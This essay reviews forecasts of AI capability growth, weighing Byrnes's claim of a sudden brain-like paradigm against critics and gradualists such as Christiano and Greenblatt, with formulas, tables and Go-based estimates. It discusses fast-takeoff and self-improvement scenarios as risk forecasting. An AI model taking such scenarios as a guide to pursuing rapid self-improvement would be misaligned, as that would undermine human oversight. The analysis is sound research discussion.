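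Byrnes (2026) reaffirmed his position in *My AGI safety research* two weeks after the proof. He has worked on the same threat since 2019, a learning algorithm centred on the cortex that is different from language models and more powerful.

### The missing argument for cheap training

Much of the case depends on the thousandfold saving in compute. Because of that saving, training would take weeks, small groups could do it, and nobody would need early revenue. Byrnes does not defend the figure in *Foom & Doom 1*. He says it comes largely from his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and refers readers to an earlier essay.

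Readers of the post offered very different figures. One put the computation of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times Byrnes's estimate for training. Another argued that counting operations is misleading, because the brain's advantage is the communication between its neurons. A calculation by OpenAI's o3, which the reader had not checked, put the hardware needed to match that communication at about 5,000 modern GPUs. Byrnes assumes that an AI could learn at least 100 times faster than a person. If all that speed had to come from hardware, the second reader's figure would imply half a million GPUs. A sudden jump would still be possible, but only the largest companies could produce it, which would rule out the "brain in a box in a basement" of Byrnes's subtitle.

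### Rival designs that only match the transformer

Another criticism is that several newer network designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer but not substantially better. The reader who raised it took this as a sign that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. The same reader cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who has written that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If Millidge is right, the simple core that Byrnes is looking for may be much like the one that language models already have.

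The comparison weakens Byrnes's argument less than it seems to, because those designs change the network but keep the same training signal. They suggest that a new architecture within the present paradigm brings little improvement, whereas Byrnes expects a change in how the system learns.

Brain-inspired work has so far lowered costs but produced no jump in ability. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes BDH-CQ, a model that the company Pathway presented in August 2026. It has only 150 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 reasoning test. A small OpenAI model scored slightly higher at about 11 times the cost, and many other models do much better. This result is weak evidence for or against Byrnes's claim, because he expects the algorithms that lead to superintelligence to look niche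 until very shortly before they reach it.

The number of people looking for a new paradigm is a better test, and it has grown. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever both think that scaling language models will not be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a handful of sceptics have left leading companies to build alternatives. The article also gives an example of a good idea that was neglected for a long time. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, the ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules.

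Rosenblatt's idea eventually succeeded with enormous amounts of computation, which nobody had in 1971. Byrnes cannot explain the new paradigm's delay by a lack of computation, because if a gaming GPU is enough, thousands of researchers already have the hardware and only the idea is missing. In June 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, so a well-funded search that found nothing by 2030 would still be consistent with his view.

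## The case that progress would stall until a new paradigm is found

Byrnes writes mostly about what happens once a new paradigm arrives. Other critics also expect language models to level off, but they are more concerned with the period before a new paradigm is found. If they are right, the present trend is a poor baseline because extrapolating it would overstate AI ability until someone finds a successor.

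### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the models are limited by the kind of data they learn from. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he explains that predicting text is feasible because the number of words is finite, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun spent at least ten years trying to train systems to predict video before text prediction took off, and found it much harder.

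LeCun proposes that a system learn a summary of a scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, and predict how the summary will change. Such a system could acquire a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. It could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. A language model produces one token after another. Generating many answers and choosing the best is, in his view, a very primitive kind of search. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. According to Brown University's (2026) report on his April lecture there, he sees language models as essentially a dead end.

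Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has a different complaint. As he recalls in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he has warned since 1998 that neural networks struggle when problems differ from those in their training data. He wants "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules like those in ordinary computer programs.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, goes further in *A Bear Case* (2025). He argues that a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data, plus a small range of similar ones around each. A model can therefore do one task superbly and fail at a nearly identical one, which would be very odd in a person. On this view, newer models have only memorised more solution templates. That helps with short tasks, but a long task eventually stops resembling any template,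 and the model loses its way. Ruthenis expected a different approach to AI to appear, probably in the 2030s.

### Trends that end without warning

In *AI scaling myths*, a 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against extrapolating from scaling laws to future abilities. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care about new abilities, and there is no law that larger models will keep acquiring them. Narayanan and Kapoor saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any person.

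They also argued that a trend line contains no sign that it is about to flatten. Processor clock speeds rose for years until, in the 2000s, manufacturers decided that further increases were too costly and mostly pointless. Aircraft speeds stopped rising in the 1970s, largely because the market preferred fuel efficiency. Both were commercial decisions, which a chart of past speeds could not have predicted. They wrote that language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. The supply of text was one constraint. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and transcribing all of YouTube would add much less than that.

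GPT-4.5's poor reception in early 2025 seemed to support the view that progress would stall without a new paradigm. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argued that people who had shortened their forecasts because scaling worked should lengthen them again if it stopped working. One reader objected that the evidence was weak, because GPT-4.5 had only about three times the compute of the recent models people compared it with, while the systems expected by 2028 to 2030 would have at least 120 times as much as GPT-4.5.

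Pretraining stalled roughly as predicted, if OpenAI's nearly flat pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 is a fair guide. But capabilities kept improving because of reasoning training, so a forecaster who expected the pretraining stall to stop AI progress overall would have been wrong.

### How the predictions have fared

Ruthenis named mathematics as a possible exception to his case. He expected that longer chains of thought would not "solve" it, but wrote that if they did, his other predictions might be invalid. He also expected reports of AI innovation to prove misleading, for example because scientists had picked a problem they already knew to be easy.

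The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 are hard to dismiss that way. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, a single model tried about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and produced 372 families of results. Solutions took about three hours of compute on average. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits all 372 with "clever new ideas".

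The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof by more than 99%, to 76,000 lines of code. Ruthenis was wrong about how far language models would get, however one defines solving mathematics.

His prediction about long tasks has also failed, at least where a computer can check the work. Redwood Research estimates that models can do some programming tasks of a month to several years, far longer than he thought memorised templates could support. He expected GPT-5 and its successors to bring only "subtle quality-of-life improvements" and meaningless gains on benchmarks. OpenAI did not build GPT-5 at the size he had in mind, but the models of 2026 improved much more than he expected.

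He may have been closer to the truth in predicting that reinforcement learning would not generalise well beyond tasks that are easy to check. Zvi still finds AI systems remarkably bad at writing, though that is one critic's judgement about one skill. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly thought in 2024 that AlphaZero-style self-play would help in only a few fields outside games, possibly including code generation. They were also right that scaling alone would not be enough, since companies had to add reasoning training.

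In September 2025, Ruthenis said in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* that he was surer than ever language models would not scale to AGI. He still gave a roughly 20% chance that they would become a transformative technology or cause a catastrophe.

LeCun's examples have held up better because they concern the physical world. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he grants that language models excel at coding and mathematics, which he describes as predictable sequences. But he says that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. This contrast fits his argument about video, but the models' success at mathematics fits less well with his argument about search, because proving an open conjecture means searching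 for something that nobody has written down.

Marcus's record is harder to score, partly because he thinks companies have quietly taken his advice. He argues in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is better because it is neurosymbolic, and that scaling had nothing to do with it. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), the code Anthropic accidentally published in March ran to more than 500,000 lines, and one study classed 98.4% of it as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would get lost.

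The share of code does not measure the share of ability, and the program does not change what the model learns from. But if Marcus is right that this was the missing ingredient, then by his account companies began adding it in late 2023, and ability kept rising as they did. The trend would then have continued through a change of method, as Greenblatt and Alexander expect.

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, which they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

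One of the tasks is to turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus had already used this task in a 2022 bet (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). AI systems now write many checkable proofs, but these do not always match the written version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appears to be a valid solution but differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Two other tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar. If Zvi is right about AI writing and it does not improve, AI will fail at both and will have to do all the other tasks for Brundage to win. So Marcus could win even though AI has made discoveries that few people expected by 2027.

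Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many, such as no AGI that year and continued hallucinations, would have been right whether or not progress was stalling. The day after OpenAI's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might not generalise beyond mathematics at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

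By mid-November his case rested mainly on money and reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he points to a 29% fall in Nvidia's share price over six months and the lack of proven profits at AI companies, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. A collapse in funding could still cause a stall by slowing the growth of compute, even if the critics are wrong about what language models can learn.

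### How long the wait might be

In his reply, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander grants that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long people would have to wait for one. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

The rule follows from a simple assumption. Suppose that today is a random moment in the interval between the last paradigm and the next. The share of the interval that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next paradigm arrives within t years if the T years so far make up at least T/(t + T) of the whole interval, and the chance of that is

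P = 1 − T/(t + T) = t/(t + T)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9+3), or 25%. Deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16 years old, so the chance of an advance as important as that reaches 25% in a little over five years. He notes that people who expect language models to reach AGI also often say three to five years. Needing a new paradigm is therefore no reason to think AGI is far off.

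The answer depends heavily on the event that starts the clock. The table applies the formula to five landmarks from Alexander's own list.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
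| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Alexander matches his opponents' views to rows in the table. LeCun thinks AGI could come from deep learning without language models, so his view fits the transformer row. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which fits the row above it. Someone who thinks the missing idea is even more basic could start from 1967 and get 8%.

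Each row is also based on a single interval that has not ended yet. Counting past advances gives a lower estimate. Deep learning and the transformer are two advances in the 59 years since 1967. If such advances arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of another within five years is about 16%, less than half the transformer row's figure. LeCun also expects AGI to need several breakthroughs. If it needed two in succession, each with the transformer row's odds, the chance of both within three years would be about 4%, and within nine years about 18%.

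Alexander thinks his figures are too cautious. In most fields, extra researchers roughly make up for ideas getting harder to find, but AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will add to the effort. If research effort doubles every three years and waiting time is measured in effort instead of years, the transformer row gives a 25% chance within about 13 months and a 50% chance in less than three years.

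That calculation assumes that all the effort goes into looking for a new paradigm, but most of it goes into improving language models. At Davos in January, LeCun complained that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench" (Fortune, 2026). It is therefore unclear how much the field's growth shortens the wait.

### From a discovery to a working system

Lindy's law estimates when a new method will be discovered, so a forecaster also has to allow for the time it takes to scale the method up. If scaling takes s years, the chance of a fully developed system within t years is the chance of a discovery within t − s years. For the transformer row and a five-year forecast, a one-year delay lowers the chance from 36% to 31%, a three-year delay lowers it to 18%, and a five-year delay, like the transformer's, lowers it to zero.

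The computers that Alexander counts on to shorten the delay do not help until people recognise that an idea is worth scaling. LeCun says that a published idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, and gives deep learning as an example. Most of the delay for deep learning came before researchers showed that it improved speech recognition. Nearly every mobile speech system was using it within eighteen months of that result.

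The next paradigm may therefore already have been published. One candidate is JEPA, LeCun's design for learning summaries of the world, and a stall might finally lead a company to train it at large scale. Companies could not simply reuse their existing training data, though, because LeCun wants such systems to learn from video, audio and scientific measurements that language-model developers tend to ignore.

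## Whether weaker versions of a new paradigm would come first

A new method's effect on the capability trend will depend on what its early versions can do. If they are weak and expensive but already useful, ability will probably rise over several years, and forecasters will see the change coming. If they can do nothing interesting until the method is almost complete, forecasters will get no warning from the trend.

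### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that for most things people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will build it first. An incredibly intelligent AI should therefore arrive after a slightly less intelligent one, which would already be transforming the world.

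Christiano tied this to a testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in his sense would mean growth nearly seven times as fast as today's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

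### Yudkowsky's thresholds

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded to the essay and then debated it with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky accepts that some weaker precursor nearly always exists, but denies that it must come years earlier or bring a proportionate share of the benefit. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

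An AI system's ability need not grow in proportion to the number of its parts. A system built on 19 of 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the finished system's ability. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. It added little to the AI technology of its day, yet it broke the trend in computer Go.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump in capability is the human brain. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the later step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those skills went unused. He argues that AI companies would make such improvements early because they want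 useful systems. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions.

Yudkowsky answers that a small genetic change greatly widened what a brain could do, whatever evolution was selecting for, so there must be designs that gain a lot of ability from a small change. He is right that such designs exist, but that does not mean AI developers will reach one in a single step. The argument about selection also applies less well to a brain-like algorithm than to language models, because few people are yet trying to make brain-like algorithms useful.

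Yudkowsky's other main example is the chain reaction. The number of neutrons in a nuclear pile after n generations is

N = N₀ · kⁿ

where N₀ is the starting number and k, the multiplication factor, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Take a million neutrons and 10,000 generations. With k at 0.999, about 45 neutrons remain. With k at 1.001, there are about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems that improve AI could behave in the same way. Below the threshold, each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and progress fizzles out. Above it, progress feeds on itself.

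But just above the threshold, each generation adds little growth. With k at 1.001, neutrons take 693 generations to double. In a pile that is quick, because a generation lasts well under a second. If one generation of AI research took a month, the same doubling would take 58 years. A threshold in AI research would cause a sudden change only if k went well past 1 in a single step or generations became very short. Christiano made a related point in the debate. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and he asked why that should wait until AI can double its ability in ten seconds.

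Some thresholds concern a system's usefulness. A participant in the 2025 discussion of Byrnes's post expected memory and continual learning to be poor at first and improve gradually, but still expected their usefulness to change suddenly. As long as a person has to check an AI system's work, the work costs at least as much as the checking. Suppose the system does a task for $1 and the check costs $25. Better models can reduce the $1, but the total stays above $25 until the system is reliable enough that no one has to check its work. The total then falls below $1.

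A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a better algorithm can also cause a jump if the number of steps it takes grows more slowly with the size of the problem. For a million items, a method that takes n² steps needs about 50,000 times as many as one that takes n · log₂ n. If the hardware for large problems already exists, the whole gain arrives at once. Christiano knew of no such case with significant economic effects, and said that a single one would make him more sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff.

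### Crowded and neglected fields

Christiano's argument depends on many people trying to build the technology, and he used this condition to explain AlphaGo. A single programmer had written most of Zen, an earlier Go program, before DeepMind put a large laboratory on the problem. He thinks the resulting jump was worth only a few years of progress. He says it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little money. He expected companies to spend so much on AI, perhaps trillions of dollars, that nobody could make a similar jump again.

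Companies have since spent heavily on AI, but mostly on language models. A brain-like algorithm that only a few researchers are working on is neglected, as computer Go was before DeepMind took it up. Christiano's own account therefore allows for a jump if a large company suddenly adopts a neglected method.

Christiano recognised in the debate that a competitor that improves faster than the established technology can bring a giant gain. People see a big leap if they wait to adopt it until it is far better, but a gradual rise if they adopt it while it is still slightly worse. Christiano was betting on early adoption.

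The two men did not agree on a bet in that conversation. Christiano expected programming assistants to start out poor, improve steadily, and speed up programming very significantly long before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that OpenAI's Codex, then new, would quickly reach annual revenue somewhere below $10 million and then roughly double it every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

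Since then the time horizon has risen from minutes to many hours, with useful assistants along the way, much as Christiano expected. Greenblatt sees the huge investment in AI as further evidence for a gradual takeoff, because gradualists predicted it and people who expected a sudden takeoff made almost no prediction about it. He thinks it should shift the odds by a factor of about two. Someone who gave a sudden takeoff even odds should lower that to about 33%, and someone who was 90% sure should lower it only to 82%. This is even weaker evidence that a new paradigm would arrive gradually, since all of these assistants are language models.

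### Early versions on large clusters

Greenblatt's replies to *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025 apply Christiano's argument to a paradigm very different from language models. He thought that if AI able to do all of AI research arrived before 2035, it was about 65% likely to come from scaling up language models. But he says his expectation of gradual progress doesn't depend much on this. He expects gradual progress mainly because he thinks that poor versions of a technology tend to come before good ones, and that researchers will first reach any given ability by using a lot of compute.

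The first brain-like algorithm that works will not be the most efficient version. Greenblatt imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, although it already beats people at some specific tasks. Byrnes thinks the finished algorithm would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so a version 1,000 times less efficient would need as much as GPT-4 did, and only a well-funded organisation could train it. Greenblatt therefore expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

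Greenblatt's answer to Byrnes's challenge to name a bottleneck is that turning a wasteful algorithm into one as efficient as the brain would be slow. At 4.5x a year, his guess for the recent pace of algorithmic progress in language models, a 1,000x improvement takes about four and a half years. A young field might move faster, because its researchers have not yet made the easy improvements. Greenblatt also grants that the data centres companies built for language models would be available for the new method. Existing hardware that a new method could use at once at full scale is called a compute overhang.

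Byrnes expects the inefficient stage to be short because of what he calls a neuroscience overhang. Researchers have already published about 100,000 detailed papers on how the brain works. He thinks that once they understand roughly how it works, they can look up the tricks they are missing. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely, especially before AI systems can automate AI research. Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, so it is hard to know how much of the literature would become useful once they settled on the right one.

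Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden gain of at least two years' progress, which he estimated as perhaps 400x in effective compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks that people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the chance of a large jump.

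### When a new method first becomes impressive

Byrnes accepts that weak versions of the new paradigm would exist, but he says they would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so nobody would find them impressive. His claim of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work between the first impressive result and superintelligence. The work before that could take decades, and all the essential parts of the algorithm would have to be in place by the end of it.

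The claim becomes easier to defend as language models improve. In 2021, a method only had to beat GPT-3 to do something new. In late 2026, it would have to beat systems that help prove famous conjectures, and a method that can do that may well be close to complete. But the jump in capability would also be smaller, because it would start from a higher level.

Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. The older programs were already fairly strong. Greenblatt replied that, if the comparison holds, language models will first automate a substantial part of human work, and a new paradigm will then overtake the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, and it fits Greenblatt's forecast better than Byrnes's.

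### Mixing in imitation

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones, for example by attaching it to a language model or training it partly on human text. He suggests something like 10²⁶ operations of imitation learning on the best data, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Even if the brain learns little by imitation, developers would do this to get useful results sooner. The new method would then join the existing trend at a lower level of ability and improve from there, perhaps faster.

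Byrnes thinks that imitation would hinder a new paradigm. A language model that sees people say X in situation Y during pretraining will tend to say X in that situation. If a person, Alice, hears Bob say X, she may instead ask him what he is talking about. Byrnes doubts that she would learn better if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever Bob says. He thinks she does gain a lot from learning to predict Bob, because she can weigh what he would say without saying it herself. As long as developers mix in imitation, Byrnes expects the result to be no better than a language model and probably worse.

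Greenblatt answers that language models do more than repeat their training data, since training on miscellaneous code from public repositories makes them better in many other contexts. He thinks people learn from one another in a similar way, though from far less data. He adds that it does not matter whether a brain-like algorithm could use imitation data without changes, because developers can modify the algorithm.

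The history of Go programs offers some support to both Greenblatt and Byrnes. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. Imitation helped DeepMind build a strong program sooner, as Greenblatt would expect. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and was stronger, as Byrnes would expect. Reasoning models were trained in the same order as AlphaGo, with reinforcement learning applied to a model that had already learned from human text. The order in which systems arrive matters most for forecasting, because a system that combines imitation with reinforcement learning will smooth the trend if it comes first, even if one trained without imitation later overtakes it.

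### What evolution implies about the parts

Another participant in the thread supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Evolution makes small changes and keeps those that help immediately. It could not have assembled 20 parts that were useless until combined, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who found only some of the parts should therefore get something of value, such as an AI that is extremely expensive to run or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. The participant also pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for 20 separate innovations, so even a "simple" core could take a lot of work to complete.

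As its author acknowledged, the argument leaves open that one part may have supplied most of the value, even if every part was useful. Suppose that 20 innovations together make an algorithm 1,000x more efficient. If they contribute equally, each is worth about 1.4x, or six weeks of progress at an effective-compute growth of 16x a year. If one is worth 100x and the other 19 together contribute the remaining 10x, finding the big one brings 20 months of progress at once. The transformer was a big innovation of this kind, but it didn't bring a sudden jump, because its advantage grew only as companies trained larger models.

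Researchers may also find the parts in a different order from evolution. One reader compared them to people copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, who may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, although the engineers who developed the engine built cruder machines that all worked. The same reader suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental ideas. Evolution then needed many genetic changes to supply a larger brain with oxygen and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher can enlarge a network by changing one number.

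Byrnes accepts that the parts are useful but thinks this is irrelevant to his claim, because a system missing an essential part would be neither superintelligent nor impressive. He also does not think developers could add the useful parts to language models. He considers the cortex the decisive component, and he says AI researchers already know about the others, such as learning from prediction errors, and use them where they help. His critic granted that reaching a first impressive system could take a lot of work, but saw no reason why the rest should take little. An argument from evolution cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows only that partial versions had some value to an animal, not how they would compare with a language model.

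### How long the human range takes in Go

Byrnes had argued that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and getting it far beyond that took little more. Greenblatt tried to measure the second part. He treats the skill of Go players as a bell curve and counts in standard deviations (SD). A skilled player is about 2 SD above the median. In a field of 100,000 to a million players, the best is about 4.5 SD above it, and Greenblatt sets strongly superhuman play 3 SD higher still, at 7.5. The distance to cover is therefore 5.5 SD. If each tenfold increase in compute brings r SD, the compute has to grow by a factor of

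M = 10^(5.5 / r)

Greenblatt bases the value of r mostly on AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program rose from about 2400 to 4000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. It went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of perhaps 1.9 SD for 2.7 times the compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute would add a little over 4 SD.

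He thinks this is too fast to be typical. Programs improve quickly late in a run partly because developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network. The network in that run was also smaller than ideal for high-level play. DeepMind's final version used a larger one and apparently needed more compute to reach both ratings. He therefore gives a range of 2 to 4 SD for Go. For AI in general, he expects about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase around the point where systems match the best humans. He can also imagine 4 to 6 SD at that stage, which would take AI through the human range very quickly.

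The table gives M for each value and its equivalent in years if effective compute grows 16x a year, the rate behind his estimate that 4x equals half a year.

| SD gained per tenfold compute | Compute needed to go from skilled to strongly superhuman | Years at 16x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (top of the range he can imagine for AI) | 8x | 0.8 |
| 4 (fast end for Go) | 24x | 1.1 |
| 2 (slow end for Go) | 560x | 2.3 |
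| 1.2 (his general estimate for AI) | 38,000x | 3.8 |

Greenblatt's rough estimate for Go is 30x to 300x, a narrower range than the formula gives. Even at the fast end for Go, more than a year would pass between a skilled system and a strongly superhuman one, and under his general estimate the gap would be nearly four years. He notes that chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the human range, although most of that history came before AlphaGo.

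The conversion into years assumes that compute for the new method grows at the ordinary rate, and a compute overhang would break that assumption. AlphaGo Zero crossed much of the range in 25 hours because DeepMind already had the hardware. If Byrnes is right that a thousandth of GPT-4's compute suffices for an AI as capable as a person, a company that could afford a run the size of GPT-4's would start with 1,000 times that amount, enough for every row of the table except the last. If Greenblatt is right that the first versions will be 1,000 times less efficient, the same run would only just reach human level. How long the crossing takes therefore depends on whether researchers make the algorithm efficient before or after they scale it up.

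Go is also an unusually favourable setting for training, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who has won. An AI that learns to run a company or do biology has no such simulator and may have to wait for real-world results. The upper end of the scale is also questionable, since no human plays 7.5 SD above the median, and Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubted that Elo ratings mean much far above human level.

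The calculation's main limitation is that it starts with a system that already plays as well as a skilled human. It leaves out the research needed to get that far, which Byrnes considers most of the work, and a forecaster cannot use it to judge whether anyone would have noticed the program earlier.

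## Which differences between paradigms undermine extrapolation

Byrnes and Greenblatt are arguing about a paradigm that nobody has built, so each has to guess how efficient it will be and how quickly it will improve. A simple model of a capability trend keeps these guesses apart:

ability = a + b · log E

Here E is effective compute, in multiples of what the best system uses today. The constant a is today's ability, and b is the ability that each tenfold increase in E adds. If E grows by a factor of G every year, then

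progress per year = b · log G

The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and Greenblatt guesses that G is 16. The base-10 logarithm of 16 is about 1.2, so b is about 15/1.2 = 12.5 points. This assumes that all progress comes from effective compute, which is a simplification, but it is good enough to show the effect of each term.

A new method that reaches any given ability with a tenth of the compute raises *a* by 12.5 points, a shift in level equal to ten months of progress.

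A new method can also have a different b. Say it gains 25 points per tenfold increase but starts 25 points behind. It overtakes the old method when

log E = (a − a′) / (b′ − b)

where a′ and b′ belong to the new method. Here that is 25 / 12.5 = 2, a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which takes about 20 months. From then on, a chart of the best systems climbs twice as fast.

Finally, a new method can temporarily change G. If developers increase its compute 100-fold in one year instead of 16-fold, ability rises by 25 points instead of 15. Once compute returns to growing 16-fold a year, ability rises at its usual rate again but stays 10 points, or eight months, ahead of the earlier trend.

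### How compute converts into ability

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-documented change in b. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web text and found that the error L fell as a power of the training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Taking logarithms turns this into the straight line above, with −log L as the ability and 0.05 as b. The line is so shallow that compute has to double 20 times to halve the error. The researchers also trained LSTMs on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as transformers did but fell behind on the later ones. Anyone who had compared the two designs only on short passages would have missed the difference.

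The transformer's lead grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77x for the amounts of compute used in 2017. The later changes to transformers that they tested raised a but barely changed the slope. So extrapolating the old trend is fairly safe while developers improve an existing design, but much less safe once a design with a different slope replaces it.

A change in b also distorts estimates of G. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Measured against LSTMs, the algorithms in this series improve by about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, their advantage stays at 2x. Both figures are correct, because the first mostly reflects the transformer's steeper slope as compute grows. A forecaster who assumed that a successor to the transformer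 would also gain 63% a year would be relying on a figure specific to the comparison with LSTMs.

Reasoning training converts compute at a different rate again. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One varies the compute spent on RL, and the other varies inference compute, which the model uses when it answers a question. Inference compute 100 times as large took the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times as much RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line has about half the slope, so it needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain:

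- 10x more RL compute is worth about 3x more inference compute.
- 10,000x more RL compute is worth about 100x more inference compute.

A later OpenAI chart fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. Earlier studies suggest that matching such a step with inference takes about 1,000x more compute, so matching it with RL would take about 1,000,000x. In the model above, b is only a third as large for RL as for pretraining.

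Ord links the poor returns to how little a model learns from RL per operation, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth of the information it gets from pretraining. A constant disadvantage would lower a without changing the slope. The slope would flatten only if the disadvantage grew during training, as it would if the model's answers lengthened in proportion to the number of training steps. Compute would then grow with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute would allow only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

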